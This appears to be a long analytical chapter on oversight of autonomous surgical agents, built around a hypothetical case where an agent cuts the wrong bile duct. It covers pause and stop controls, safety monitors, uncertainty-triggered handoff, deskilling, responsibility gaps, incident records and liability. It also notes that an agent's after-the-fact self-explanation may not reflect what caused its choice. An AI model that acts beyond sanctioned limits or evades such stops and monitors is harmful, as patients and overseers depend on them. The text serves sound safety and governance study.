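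A surgeon might react faster than a driver because she is watching one small area closely, or more slowly if she has to pick up other instruments. Trials should measure this reaction time. Researchers already measure something similar with Symani, a robot for microsurgery that disconnects the surgeon's controls when a movement exceeds certain limits. *Real-time digital assistance improves surgeon efficiency and autonomy in robotic microvascular anastomosis* records how long surgeons take to regain control and whether their explanation of the interruption matches the system's. The match matters because a surgeon who misunderstands why an agent stopped may repeat the mistake that caused the stop.

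None of these delays explains the gallbladder injury. The surgeon looked in time but agreed with the agent, so being able to take over instantly would not have helped.

### Whether supervisors stay able to take over

A surgeon who supervises an agent gets less practice at the task she may suddenly have to perform. The best figures on this loss of skill come from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the video. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without such software before and after four Polish centres introduced it. The proportion in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

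This wasn't a randomised trial, and the patients or the workload may have changed at the same time. The software also only advises, and the doctors kept handling the instrument themselves. Still, the doctors were experienced and had used the software for only a few months. A surgeon who stopped clipping ducts altogether would lose practice in both recognising and handling them, so it would be surprising if her skill held up better than theirs.

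In *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, a review of 60 publications, Manfredi, Annicchiarico and Gravante (2026) conclude that human oversight isn't a sufficient safeguard by itself. Whoever takes over has to remain competent, know what is going on and recognise that the system has failed. They assign a fallback to each task. If a robot that advances the colonoscope loses its way, the doctor steers by hand, and if robotic help with treatment fails, the doctor overrides it at once and finishes conventionally. Each fallback depends on a doctor who can still do the work without the machine.

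Less experienced surgeons may need to take over more often. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a robot moved the camera by itself during two live operations. A surgeon with 27 years' experience never had to correct the view by hand, while one with five years' experience did so four times. One operation per surgeon is very little evidence, and correcting a camera is easy. But if the pattern holds for cutting and clipping, the surgeons who most often need to take over from the agent will be those with the least experience to draw on.

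Hospitals could require surgeons to do a certain share of operations by hand and to rehearse takeovers in a simulator. This would use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, but patients would probably approve. Everyone interviewed for *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* expected the surgeon to be physically present even if the robot did the operating. They valued the surgeon's medical knowledge, which surgeons won't keep in practice just by being present.

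### Who would dare to press the button

Some hospitals already let any staff member halt care. Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, borrowed the idea from Toyota, whose assembly workers can pull a cord to stop the line. TeamSTEPPS, a teamwork course developed by US government agencies, teaches staff to raise an ignored concern at least twice and to "stop the line" if they find a serious safety breach.

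Under the two-challenge rule, the nurse would have spoken again when the surgeon let the agent continue. If the surgeon had been holding the clip applier herself, the nurse could have done little more, short of grabbing her arm. But an agent can be fitted with a second stop control, so a nurse could halt the cut without touching the surgeon.

A scrub nurse who has the power to stop the agent might not use it. Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 55 medical students to work with a surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged them. When the surgeon later gave a mistaken instruction in a simulated operation, 82 per cent of the encouraged students spoke up, against 30 per cent of the discouraged ones. Experienced scrub nurses may respond differently from medical students, but this is a very large difference for a surgeon's manner to make. A hospital policy on stopping the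 agent would have to work even when the surgeon is discouraging.

A nurse might find it easier to press a stop button than to contradict a surgeon, because the nurse is stopping a machine. It could also be harder, because everyone sees the robot stop and a remark is easier to take back. Whether a nurse presses the button probably depends a lot on what happened the last time someone pressed it without good reason.

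National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, has campaigned for more protection, and its 2024 bill of rights on AI includes a right to exercise professional judgement. The campaign is mainly about software that scores how ill patients are or how many nurses they need. A nurse can override such software in a minute or two by recording a different assessment, if the program allows it. In the operating room, she could make little use of the right without a control she could reach while wearing sterile gloves, and the state laws that reserve nursing titles for humans don't provide one. The most useful part of any override law would probably be a ban on punishing staff for stopping an agent in good faith, because fear of punishment may keep them from stopping it.

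European law largely leaves the hospital to decide who may stop the agent. Article 14 gives the stop function to the people who oversee the system, and under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital must choose people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". If it chose only the surgeon, the nurse would have no right to stop the agent under these rules. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* expects scrub nurses to supervise robots that assist at the table. It would be odd to trust nurses to stop those robots but not a robot that operates.

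### Letting everyone pause and only some people resume

The argument for letting everyone pause the agent is that being unsure is enough to justify a pause, while deciding what to do next takes much more knowledge, such as an understanding of the anatomy before a cut. If only the surgeon can pause the agent, anyone else with doubts has to convince the person whose judgement is in question. Because resuming allows the irreversible step to go ahead, it should be up to the surgeon, or to the surgeon and the anaesthetist together if the pause was about the patient's circulation.

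Suppose, for illustration, that the agent picks the wrong duct in 2 of every 1,000 operations. Staff pause it in 80 per cent of those cases, but also in 2 per cent of the 998 in which it is right. That makes 1.6 useful pauses and about 20 false ones, so more than nine in ten pauses are mistaken. If each false pause takes a minute, the hospital loses about 20 minutes over 1,000 operations and prevents one or two severe injuries, which is well worth it. If every pause led to open surgery, about 20 patients would get a large wound unnecessarily, and pausing would be much harder to justify.

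The length of the delay therefore depends on what staff must do after a stop. In the two gallbladder removals with the humanoid robot, the team counted 11 pauses of less than a minute and regarded them as a normal part of surgery. The five pauses of more than three minutes occurred when staff had to recalibrate the robot or move it to a new position. A stop control that leaves the arms in place should cause only a short pause. But surgeons were controlling that robot directly, so the figures don't include the time an agent might need to find its place again.

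Interruptions can also cause failures. In *Body and Soul* (2026), one AI system supervised another that controlled a household robot, and could correct it or take over. Under supervision, the robot failed 11 tasks that it had completed alone, and the supervisor had intervened in all 11. In three of them, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover program then kept the gripper closed, so the robot could not try again. In another, the supervisor told the robot to fetch a spatula that it was already using to stir corn. A nurse would be unlikely to make that mistake, and the supervisor did more than pause the robot. But even an agent that is only paused has to cope with whatever changed while it was waiting. *RoboAssist* (2026), which tested a humanoid robot for surgical assistance, reports that the robot completed 81 per cent of tasks in which people changed the order of their requests. Developers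 should test stopping and resuming as thoroughly as they test the operation itself.

Staff may also stop taking pauses seriously. If 19 out of 20 are unnecessary, a surgeon may resume out of habit. In the gallbladder case, the surgeon could have pressed "resume" as easily as she let the agent continue. Before resuming, she must first answer the nurse's doubt aloud. If the nurse still disagreed, the surgeon could ask a second surgeon to look, or inject dye and take an X-ray of the ducts. The X-ray would provide evidence independent of the video image, which may have misled both her and the agent.

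This gives the nurse the power to demand a better look, but not a veto. As with a hold the anaesthetist requests, the surgeon should be able to resume at once if bleeding makes waiting dangerous, but the patient in the gallbladder case was not bleeding.

Limiting voice commands to a few recognised speakers prevents accidents, but anyone should be able to pause the agent by voice. The pause command should be a phrase that nobody uses by chance, because people in operating rooms say "stop" about other things, such as suction or music.

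### When the agent should stop itself

Either the human decides when to intervene, or the robot signals that it needs help. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that the first approach requires someone to watch the robot continuously and predict correctly what it will do next. In the study, a research version of the da Vinci robot therefore estimated its own uncertainty while handling soft tissue, so that it could pass control to a human before failing.

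ThriftyDAgger, a method described in *Physical AI*, is one way for a robot to decide when to request help from a supervisor. The robot runs several versions of its control program on the same situation. If their outputs differ, the situation is probably unlike those in the training data. The robot also estimates the probability that the task will fail. It requests help when either the difference between outputs or the estimated risk of failure crosses a threshold, which developers set according to how much of a supervisor's time is available. The robot takes back control once its chosen action matches the supervisor's and the estimated risk has dropped below a second threshold.

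*Physical AI* notes that "risk" here means the risk of not completing the task, not the risk of physical harm. The gallbladder agent's task was to clip and cut a tube, and it succeeded. If all its versions had learned from the same clear anatomy, they might also have agreed on the wrong duct. Asking for help when uncertain is useful, but it doesn't prevent errors the agent makes with confidence.

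A separate safety monitor, like the one that ran alongside the robot's main program in *RoboAssist*, can catch some of these. In tests where the danger lay in a blind spot of the robot's cameras, switching on the monitor raised the rate of successful protective responses from 40 to 100 per cent. A monitor for the gallbladder agent, like a protective boundary, would need a source of information other than the video, such as a dye image of the ducts.

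The agent should ask while it is still in a safe state and early enough for the surgeon to work out what is wrong, for example before the first clip. If the surgeon doesn't respond, it should wait, since she might not have noticed. A torn artery is the hard case because waiting is dangerous. The agent might then have to keep pressure on the vessel while calling for help, instead of letting go because its program now assigns control to the surgeon.

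The agent also shouldn't hand back control repeatedly. If it has asked the surgeon to take over two or three times in one operation, she would probably do better to finish by hand, because she could then keep her attention on the tissue instead of having to reorient herself each time.

### Withdrawing the agent from the hospital

A surgeon who distrusts the agent can decline to use it, but that protects only her own patients. Article 26 of the AI Act requires a hospital to suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. The hospital must then inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must also report any serious incident to the provider immediately and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

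The manufacturer can often act faster by disabling the software in every hospital at once. It should do so only between operations, because a remote shutdown halfway through a gallbladder removal would be an emergency stop by someone who can't see the patient.

Withdrawing an agent also gets harder the longer a hospital relies on it. If surgeons have lost practice and managers have built the operating lists around the agent, suspending it means cancelling operations, and leaders may persuade themselves that the risk is tolerable. A partial withdrawal, such as barring the agent from inflamed gallbladders on the day the warning arrived, would often be enough.

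## Who can be blamed, and who must explain the error

Suspending an agent that cut a patient's bile duct protects the next patient, but the injured patient will want to know how the injury happened and whose fault it was. One person may have to explain the injury while another is to blame for it. For example, if the hospital appoints a new head of surgery the following week, she may have to explain the injury to the board, although nobody could reasonably blame her for it.

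*Moral responsibility* here means being a fitting target of praise or blame for an outcome. *Accountability* means being obliged to explain the outcome to others and accept their judgement.

Most accounts of blame require at least that the person had enough control over what happened and knew enough about it, according to Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*. People who are at fault for their own ignorance or lack of control can still be blamed, so a surgeon who never opens safety notices can't defend herself by saying she hadn't read one.

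### The argument that nobody is responsible

A *responsibility gap* is a case in which someone comes to harm and no human meets the usual conditions for being responsible for it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would create such cases. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
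2. Somebody has this control over an ordinary machine. The manufacturer specifies what it will do, and an operator who follows the manual takes over control on those terms.
3. A machine that goes on learning while in use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. For some of its actions, it is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible.

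One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. Another is a robot dog that learns to gallop to save battery power, then runs into a small child.

Robert Sparrow (2007) reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons by ruling out each candidate for blame. Suppose a weapon chooses its own target and does something that would be a war crime if a person did it. Its programmers can say they warned the army that its choices were unpredictable, and the commanding officer can say that she didn't choose the target. Punishing the weapon is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, since a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it. Surgery has no equivalent rule. Surgeons and patients already accept that some complications are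 nobody's fault, so a gap in responsibility wouldn't by itself make it wrong to use an agent.

Matthias's third premise is also less of a problem in surgery. SRT-H learned from recorded demonstrations before its tests, and a hospital could insist that its agent stay the same between updates. Matthias's partial answer is that nobody can read what a neural network has learned, even after it has stopped learning. People can only try it on examples and watch what it does.

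The first premise is harder to accept. Matthias says in a footnote that statistics about a machine's performance don't help to settle responsibility because they don't guarantee against errors. But people can deserve blame for taking a risk without knowing when it will do harm. A drunk driver is to blame for a crash even though he couldn't predict which journey would end in one. If a manufacturer knew that its agent chose the wrong duct in one inflamed gallbladder out of five and sold it for inflamed gallbladders anyway, the manufacturer would be to blame for the injuries, even though it couldn't have predicted which patients would be injured.

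Matthias considers having a human expert check the machine's work and take responsibility for it. He rejects this for his example of a cancer-diagnosis program because the program is meant to help in places that have no expert. A surgical agent at level 3 does have an expert watching it, so the argument for a responsibility gap depends on whether the supervising surgeon could have caught the error.

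### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that people use "responsibility gap" for several problems with different causes. The examples in the table apply their distinctions to the gallbladder case.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the gallbladder case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Everyone involved has a good excuse for the wrong cut |
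| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions and reasons to each other | The surgeon can't tell the patient why the agent took one duct for the other |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | A public hospital can't justify approving the agent because the manufacturer keeps the test results secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Nobody at the hospital thinks it is their job to pass on safety warnings |

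Matthias was writing about culpability, which is harder to establish when nobody can interpret the program. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also attribute this difficulty to trade secrecy, unclear professional duties and the number of people involved in any large project, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. The lost warning in the gallbladder case has nothing to do with machine learning. The hospital could have mislaid a notice about a faulty stapler in the same way, and a more transparent agent wouldn't have made the hospital's internal mail more reliable.

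### Philosophers who deny the gap

Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He thinks that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including demanding answers and trying to change future behaviour, and that people can adapt them to new technology. After the wrong cut, the patient can still demand an explanation from the hospital, and the manufacturer can still correct the agent. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks nothing can be done after an autonomous machine makes an error, but it is less convincing as a reply to Matthias, because a patient can receive a full explanation and still find that nobody deserves blame.

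*Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) considers blame through feelings such as resentment, which are appropriate towards people but not towards a car that breaks down. The paper defends taking the same detached attitude to AI systems, and concludes that these systems don't undermine the ways we hold people responsible. That seems right about the agent, but ruling out the agent doesn't show that a human is to blame. Sparrow also ruled out blaming the machine, as a step in his argument that there is a responsibility gap.

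Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) accept that there will be nobody to blame for some harms, but they don't find this new or especially troubling. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe their view, bridges sometimes collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this if engineers have made the risk as low as they can. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for AI, the way engineers have for bridges. The objection applies strongly to a gallbladder agent, because no hospital has enough experience with one to say how much testing or supervision is reasonable.

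Simpson and Müller are still right that an injury nobody is to blame for needn't be a scandal. A careful surgeon can cut the wrong duct by hand when the anatomy is misleading enough. A more worrying gap would be one where nobody is to blame for an error because an agent made it, though we would blame a surgeon who made the same error by hand.

### Blame in the gallbladder case

The table applies the two conditions for blame to the people and organisations in the gallbladder case.

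| Party | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | She could have stopped the agent before the cut | She knew about the inflammation and the nurse's doubt, but not about the manufacturer's warning |
| Scrub nurse | She could speak, but had no recognised right to stop the agent | She suspected it had the wrong duct |
| Hospital | It could have kept the agent away from inflamed gallbladders or told the surgeon about the problem | It had received the warning two weeks earlier |
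| Manufacturer | It could have changed the software or blocked its use on inflamed tissue | It knew the agent was less reliable there, but knew nothing about this patient |

The surgeon deserves some blame. She didn't choose the duct, and she had a fair excuse for not knowing about the agent's weakness. But she knew that cutting a duct can't be undone and that an experienced colleague had doubts. A pause or an X-ray of the ducts would have taken a few minutes. Her fault was not checking, which is less serious than knowingly taking the risk described in the warning.

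The nurse doesn't deserve blame, because the surgeon had looked at the screen and made a decision. One could say she should have spoken a second time, as the two-challenge rule requires, but this mild criticism would be unfair if the hospital had never taught her the rule.

The hospital seems to be most at fault because it knew about the problem and had the power to act. Finding the individuals responsible could be harder. Suppose the equipment department received the warning and assumed that the surgeons had their own copy, while the surgical department assumed that the equipment department would pass on anything important. Each employee then has a partial excuse. The hospital's leaders have a weaker one, because it was their job to decide who should pass on warnings.

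The manufacturer disclosed the problem, which counts in its favour. Whether disclosure was enough depends on how much less reliable the agent was. A warning might be enough for a slight loss of accuracy, but if the agent often chose the wrong duct in inflamed tissue, the manufacturer should have blocked its use there until it had fixed the problem.

There is no responsibility gap here, since several people or organisations are at fault. We have to change the case to produce one. Suppose the hospital passes on the warning, everyone follows it, and the gallbladder isn't inflamed. The agent clips the correct duct, then moves its scissors to the common bile duct and cuts it within half a second. We would certainly blame a surgeon who did this by hand. But the supervising surgeon has no time to react, and if thorough testing never revealed such behaviour, the manufacturer also has a good excuse.

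That would be a real gap, but it might not last. After the first such injury, the manufacturer and the hospitals would know that the agent could cause one, and anyone who carried on as before would be to blame for the next. A software update could then reopen the gap by introducing a new kind of error.

### Whether team membership changes the answer

Lang and colleagues discuss a hypothetical case in which a radiologist thinks a tumour may be malignant. A program that is usually more accurate than him classifies it as benign, so he defers to the program, and the patient dies. Some philosophers would put all the blame on him because he was working with the program. Lang and colleagues find this strange, since working with someone is normally a reason not to take all the blame.

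If a human assistant had misidentified the duct, both the assistant and the surgeon might deserve blame. The agent can't deserve any, but that doesn't make the surgeon more blameworthy, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided. How much she deserves depends on her own conduct. It doesn't depend on whether the hospital calls the agent a tool or a team member, because the name doesn't change what she knew or could have done.

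What the agent is called could affect blame indirectly. If the hospital had told surgeons to trust the agent as they would an experienced colleague, the surgeon would have a better excuse for trusting it over the nurse, and the hospital would be more to blame.

### Three ways to assign responsibility

One view is that responsibility always stays with individual humans. Lang and colleagues report that the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci holds whoever delegates a task to a machine responsible for it. This view fits cases where the machine carries out a decision a person has already made. It fits the half-second cut less well, because the surgeon only used a well-tested agent as intended. Lang and colleagues object that causing a harm isn't enough to make someone morally responsible for it.

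A second option is to hold the team responsible as a group. Groups can fail in ways that no individual does. The nurse had a doubt and the hospital had a warning, and combining them would probably have saved the duct. But blaming the whole operating team would mean blaming the nurse, who did what she could, and the anaesthetist, who may have been watching the blood pressure. The hospital is a better candidate for group responsibility because it makes decisions through stable procedures and can change them, while a team that comes together for one operation may never work together again.

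Lang and colleagues propose that people voluntarily share responsibility for harms that aren't strictly their fault. They identify four duties that become hard to fulfil when nobody understands how an AI system reaches its results. They would have hospitals and clinicians explain the results to patients and answer for past harm, and have developers and their companies anticipate errors and prevent them from happening again.

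Lang and colleagues argue that all these parties have reason to take responsibility because they chose to make or use a system that they knew they couldn't fully understand. They classify taking responsibility as *forced supererogation*, a term from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. A person in this position has no merely acceptable option and must either do something especially praiseworthy or do something wrong for which nobody could blame them.

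The idea of a wrong without blame is puzzling, and a company that refused these duties could ignore it. A contract would bind the company more firmly. Lang and colleagues wrote about diagnostic software and leave open whether their proposal suits other uses of AI, but a hospital and a manufacturer of surgical agents could easily write the duties into the purchase agreement before the first operation.

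A signed agreement can oblige the surgeon to explain the injury and apologise for it, and the manufacturer to investigate, but it can't make a blameless person guilty. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, a paper on responsibility gaps in medicine, therefore describes the proposal as a form of shared answerability. The agreement should assign each duty to someone who can carry it out. It would be unfair if a hospital used it to assign every duty to its surgeons, who may not feel free to refuse.

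These approaches can therefore be combined. Individuals should get only the blame they deserve, which may sometimes be none. The hospital can be at fault as an organisation, and an agreement can ensure that someone is accountable in every case.

### How people assign blame

The largest study of public opinion on the question is the 2020 iRobotSurgeon survey, which Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues (2022) report in *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*. Its 2,191 participants, from 78 countries, read five short stories in which a patient was harmed. After each one, they chose who was most responsible: the surgeon, the robot's manufacturer, the hospital or someone else.

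| Story | Most common answers |
|---|---|
| A surgeon operating through a remote-controlled robot opens a major blood vessel | Surgeon, 68 per cent |
| A robotic telescope malfunctions and misleads the surgeon about where a blood vessel is | Manufacturer, 70 per cent |
| A robot puts a screw in the wrong place in the spine, although the surgeon programmed it correctly | Manufacturer, 63 per cent |
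| A robot replaces a hip as planned while a surgeon supervises, but the patient's pain gets worse | Surgeon, 46 per cent |
| A robot can't manage a complication during an operation it invented | Manufacturer, 37 per cent; surgeon, 33 per cent; hospital, 23 per cent |

Jamjoom and colleagues conclude that people blame even surgeons who had no role in the decisions. Their evidence is the last story, in which the robot makes the decisions and a third of respondents still blamed the surgeon. But the surgeon in that story referred the patient for the operation, and some respondents may have blamed her for that. In the hip story, the surgeon recommended and supervised the operation.

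The survey has other weaknesses. The researchers recruited some people through social networks and paid others a dollar each through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Respondents were disproportionately male, highly educated and medically trained, and 27 of the countries had only one respondent each. Respondents couldn't divide the blame between parties, although 166 answers came with a comment that more than one was responsible. In another 308 answers, about 3 per cent of the total, people wrote that nobody was responsible. That figure is probably too low, because "nobody" wasn't on the list and respondents had to choose "another party" and then explain.

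Medical training has no clear effect on whom people blame. In the iRobotSurgeon survey, people who worked in healthcare were slightly more likely to blame the surgeon and less likely to blame the manufacturer. But in another public survey, *Robotic surgery*, medical participants were more likely than other people to hold manufacturers liable and less likely to hold doctors liable.

Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the surgeon's position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. Jamjoom and colleagues cite a study of cars with shared control in which people blamed the human driver more when both the driver and the machine had made an error.

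Their survey only partly supports Elish. Large majorities blamed the manufacturer in the telescope and spinal screw cases. Respondents learned in both cases that the machine had failed, and in the spinal case that an investigation had cleared the surgeon. They had no such information in the two most autonomous cases, and opinion was split. People may blame the surgeon by default when nobody has established what went wrong. An earlier experiment by Kim and Hinds is consistent with this, since participants blamed humans less when a robot's decisions were more transparent.

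A hospital could make its surgeon a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a wider system's failure, while reporting only true facts. For example, it could report that she ignored a nurse's doubt but omit that the hospital had failed to warn her.

For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026), Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. The interviewees expected to hand tasks over to AI agents but remain responsible for them. One physician said, "If something goes wrong, in the end it's still me who is responsible." Physicians talked more about answering for bad outcomes, while nurses talked more about having to notice a mistake and step in.

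The participants were volunteers, interviewed by video for 30 to 45 minutes. They had just received a standard briefing on what an agent was, and they mostly imagined agents that schedule appointments, write documentation or arrange discharges. The results therefore describe what some clinicians expect from administrative software, and can't establish what happens after a surgical robot injures someone. Expecting the arrangement is also different from agreeing that it is fair. Some worried about losing control of work they would still have to answer for, and wanted to be able to trace and audit what an agent had done.

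### What investigators need to reconstruct an error

Many hospitals already have part of the record. Surgery generates video recordings and measurements of instrument movement, according to Seifi, Sahrai and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in General Surgery*. The record of an operation with an agent would need several more kinds of evidence.

| Record | What it could establish |
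|---|---|
| Video from inside the abdomen, with sound from the room | What everyone could see, and when the nurse spoke |
| The agent's log | Which tube it identified as the cystic duct, how confident it was and what it did next |
| Movements of the arms and instruments | Whether the machinery did what the software ordered |
| Software version and settings | Which program made the choice, and whether a recent update had changed it |
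| Authorisations | Who chose the task, set the level of autonomy and let the agent continue |
| Safety notices and receipts | Who knew about the problem with inflamed tissue, and who should have known |

These records need a common clock. If the video runs three seconds behind the agent's log, investigators may not be able to tell whether the nurse spoke before or after the clip closed. To protect staff privacy, the hospital could delete the sound after an uneventful operation.

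The authorisation record should show what was on the surgeon's screen when she pressed the button, and whether the agent had marked the tube it meant to clip. Otherwise, the record in the gallbladder case would say only that she approved clipping and cutting the cystic duct, and someone reading it might think she had approved the cut that the agent made.

The manufacturer or the hospital should also keep a working copy of the exact software version. Investigators could run it again on the recorded video and see whether it made the same choice. They could then remove some smoke from the image, or substitute a gallbladder without inflammation, to find out what affected the choice. The test is limited because a recording can't show how the tissue would have moved if the agent had pulled it differently. Still, nobody can run such a test on a surgeon, who can't look at the duct again without knowing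 how the operation ended.

### Reviewing an error by an agent that cannot testify

Hospitals usually examine a serious injury in two ways. At a case review, the surgeon describes the operation and colleagues question her decisions. In a *root-cause analysis*, a small group interviews the people involved and traces the injury back to the conditions that made it possible, such as a missing procedure or a confusing display.

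Investigators can't rely on the agent to explain its own error. SRT-H produces instructions in ordinary language, but an instruction to clip the left tube doesn't explain why the program identified that tube as the cystic duct. A language model could generate a fluent explanation afterwards, but that explanation might have little to do with what caused the choice. Investigators should give more weight to repeated tests of the software than to anything it generates about itself.

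Someone also has to answer on the agent's behalf. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines public accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it did, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. An engineer from the manufacturer could be the actor at a hospital review, provided the hospital was free to restrict or return the agent. The engineer's employer has an interest in the result, so an independent expert should have access to the same logs and software as the engineer.

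Investigators have learned to distrust "human error" as the final answer in a root-cause analysis, because it doesn't explain why the error was easy to make or why nobody caught it. "AI error" leaves the same questions open. In the gallbladder case, investigators would still have to ask why the agent was working on inflamed tissue, why the warning didn't reach its intended recipient, and why one person could dismiss the nurse's doubt.

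They would also have to choose remedies that work. Patient safety specialists generally consider reminders and retraining weak, because people forget, and prefer changes that make the error hard to repeat. For example, software that wouldn't start until the surgeon had confirmed reading the safety notices would be a much stronger remedy than a memo asking staff to read them.

The Joint Commission expects the hospitals it accredits to take no more than 45 business days to analyse an event that causes death or severe harm. The manufacturer may update the agent more than once in that time, so on the day of the injury the hospital should preserve the software version that was in use.

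In their 2025 guidance, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to monitor the performance of AI tools after introducing them, and to report safety events confidentially to an independent body. The reports are voluntary and leave out identifying details, which should make hospitals more willing to send them. If several hospitals reported errors involving the wrong duct in inflamed tissue, others could learn of the pattern before one of their own patients was injured. But an anonymous report doesn't make anyone accountable to the injured patient, who needs to know what happened during their own operation.

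### What the patient must be told

*How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?* (Chappell and Teven, 2023) describes an invented patient, Ms A, whose surgeon recommends an AI-assisted robotic operation for swelling after breast cancer treatment. She worries that a machine will perform parts of it, even though the surgeon will be in the room throughout.

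Chappell and Teven say the surgeon should explain which parts are automated and what she will be doing while they run. She should describe the alternatives, including the same robot without AI and open surgery, and admit that she can't know exactly how the software reaches its decisions. If Ms A still prefers the older operation, the surgeon should perform it or, if she isn't comfortable doing so, seek help from a colleague who is. They say this applies even if the AI-assisted version has better results.

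Telling Ms A that nobody fully understands the software is honest but does little to help her decide. Knowing how often the system fails in patients like her, and whether the surgeon could correct a failure in time, would help her more. If there are too few such patients to give a figure, the surgeon should say so.

In the gallbladder case, the hospital's loss of the safety notice also affected the patient's consent. The surgeon didn't know that the agent was less reliable in inflamed tissue, so she could neither take precautions nor let the patient weigh that risk. The patient may have agreed to the agent because of results from easier cases.

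After an injury, the patient should hear who or what performed each step. An accurate account would be that the agent cut the wrong duct under the surgeon's supervision, that a nurse questioned it, and that the surgeon looked and let it continue. Blaming a mechanical malfunction would be false. If the surgeon said only that she had cut the wrong duct, she would be taking the blame honourably but leaving out the agent. The record of the operation should include the accurate account and the software version, because the surgeon who repairs the duct may work at another hospital.

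Lang and colleagues suggest that their radiologist tell the patient that he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, that this led to grave harm, and that he is sorry to have failed in his duty as a doctor. They acknowledge the fear that such an apology will invite a lawsuit, but reply that a good AI system should reduce the total number of errors, so doctors needn't be worse off overall. That won't reassure a surgeon facing a lawsuit over one patient, and whether she can apologise safely depends partly on the law.

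The surgeon can describe what she saw on the day of the operation, but she may not know about the warning until the investigation finds it. The hospital therefore owes the patient at least one more conversation. Someone from its management should be there to explain what happened to the warning, so that the surgeon doesn't have to apologise for a failure that wasn't hers. If the tests never reveal why the agent chose that duct, the hospital should tell the patient that too, and say whether it still uses the agent.

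## Who is legally liable when the agent errs

The patient in the gallbladder case needs a second operation to repair the bile duct, and someone has to pay for it. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm. It often falls on people who deserve blame, but a hospital can owe compensation for an employee's mistake even if it hired, trained and supervised that employee well.

No court is known to have ruled on an agent like the one in the gallbladder case. Basile, Bolcato and colleagues (2026), in *When Intuition Meets the Algorithm*, found no relevant judgments even on software that helps orthopaedic surgeons make decisions. Judges will have to apply doctrines developed for people and simpler machines, and their choice will depend partly on what they think the agent is.

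| Picture of the agent | Doctrine | Who pays | What the patient must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Negligence | The surgeon | She owed the patient a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful surgeon, and so caused the injury |
| Tool | Product liability | The manufacturer | The agent was defective, and the defect caused the injury |
| Subordinate | Vicarious liability | The hospital, as employer | Someone working for the hospital committed a legal wrong in the course of that work |
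| Subordinate | Borrowed-servant rule | The surgeon, in the hospital's place | The same, and that the surgeon controlled how the subordinate worked at the time |
| Subordinate | Captain of the ship | The surgeon | Someone assisting in the operating room committed a legal wrong while the surgeon was in charge |
| Credentialed practitioner | Negligent credentialing | The hospital | It was careless in granting or renewing privileges, and a careful decision would have prevented the injury |
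| Legal person | The agent's own liability | The agent, from money set aside for it | The agent fell below whatever standard the law set for it |

The patient doesn't have to choose between treating the agent as a tool, a team member or a colleague. Her lawyer would probably sue the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer together, on every theory that local law allows.

### The agent as a tool

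Courts would most likely first consider whether the surgeon was negligent. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts hold the human professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists.

The standard of care is hard to establish because courts usually take it from what careful practitioners do, and surgeons have no custom for supervising an agent. In gallbladder removal, by contrast, surgeons customarily don't cut until they have the critical view of safety, with both tubes plainly visible. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how the lack of a custom can expose clinicians to liability whichever way they decide. They may be liable for the error if they follow a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding information if they reject a correct one. Basile and colleagues expect that as the software becomes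 better validated, surgeons will need better reasons to depart from its advice.

The patient's expert witness could avoid most of this uncertainty by relying on the older custom that the surgeon should know which tube is which before allowing a cut, whoever holds the clip applier. The nurse's doubt also gave the surgeon a reason to check, so the patient's claim is fairly strong. But inflamed anatomy sometimes misleads careful surgeons, and the surgeon's own expert could testify that most of them would have seen a cystic duct on that screen.

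Product liability requires a defect in the product's manufacture, its design, or its instructions and warnings. The agent's arms worked as intended, so the argument would be about design and warnings. In many American states, the patient must show that a safer design was feasible. She could point to an agent that outlines the duct it has chosen and waits for confirmation, which is probably easier than finding the fault inside a neural network. The wrong cut alone may not prove a defect, because a reasonably safe agent can still make occasional mistakes.

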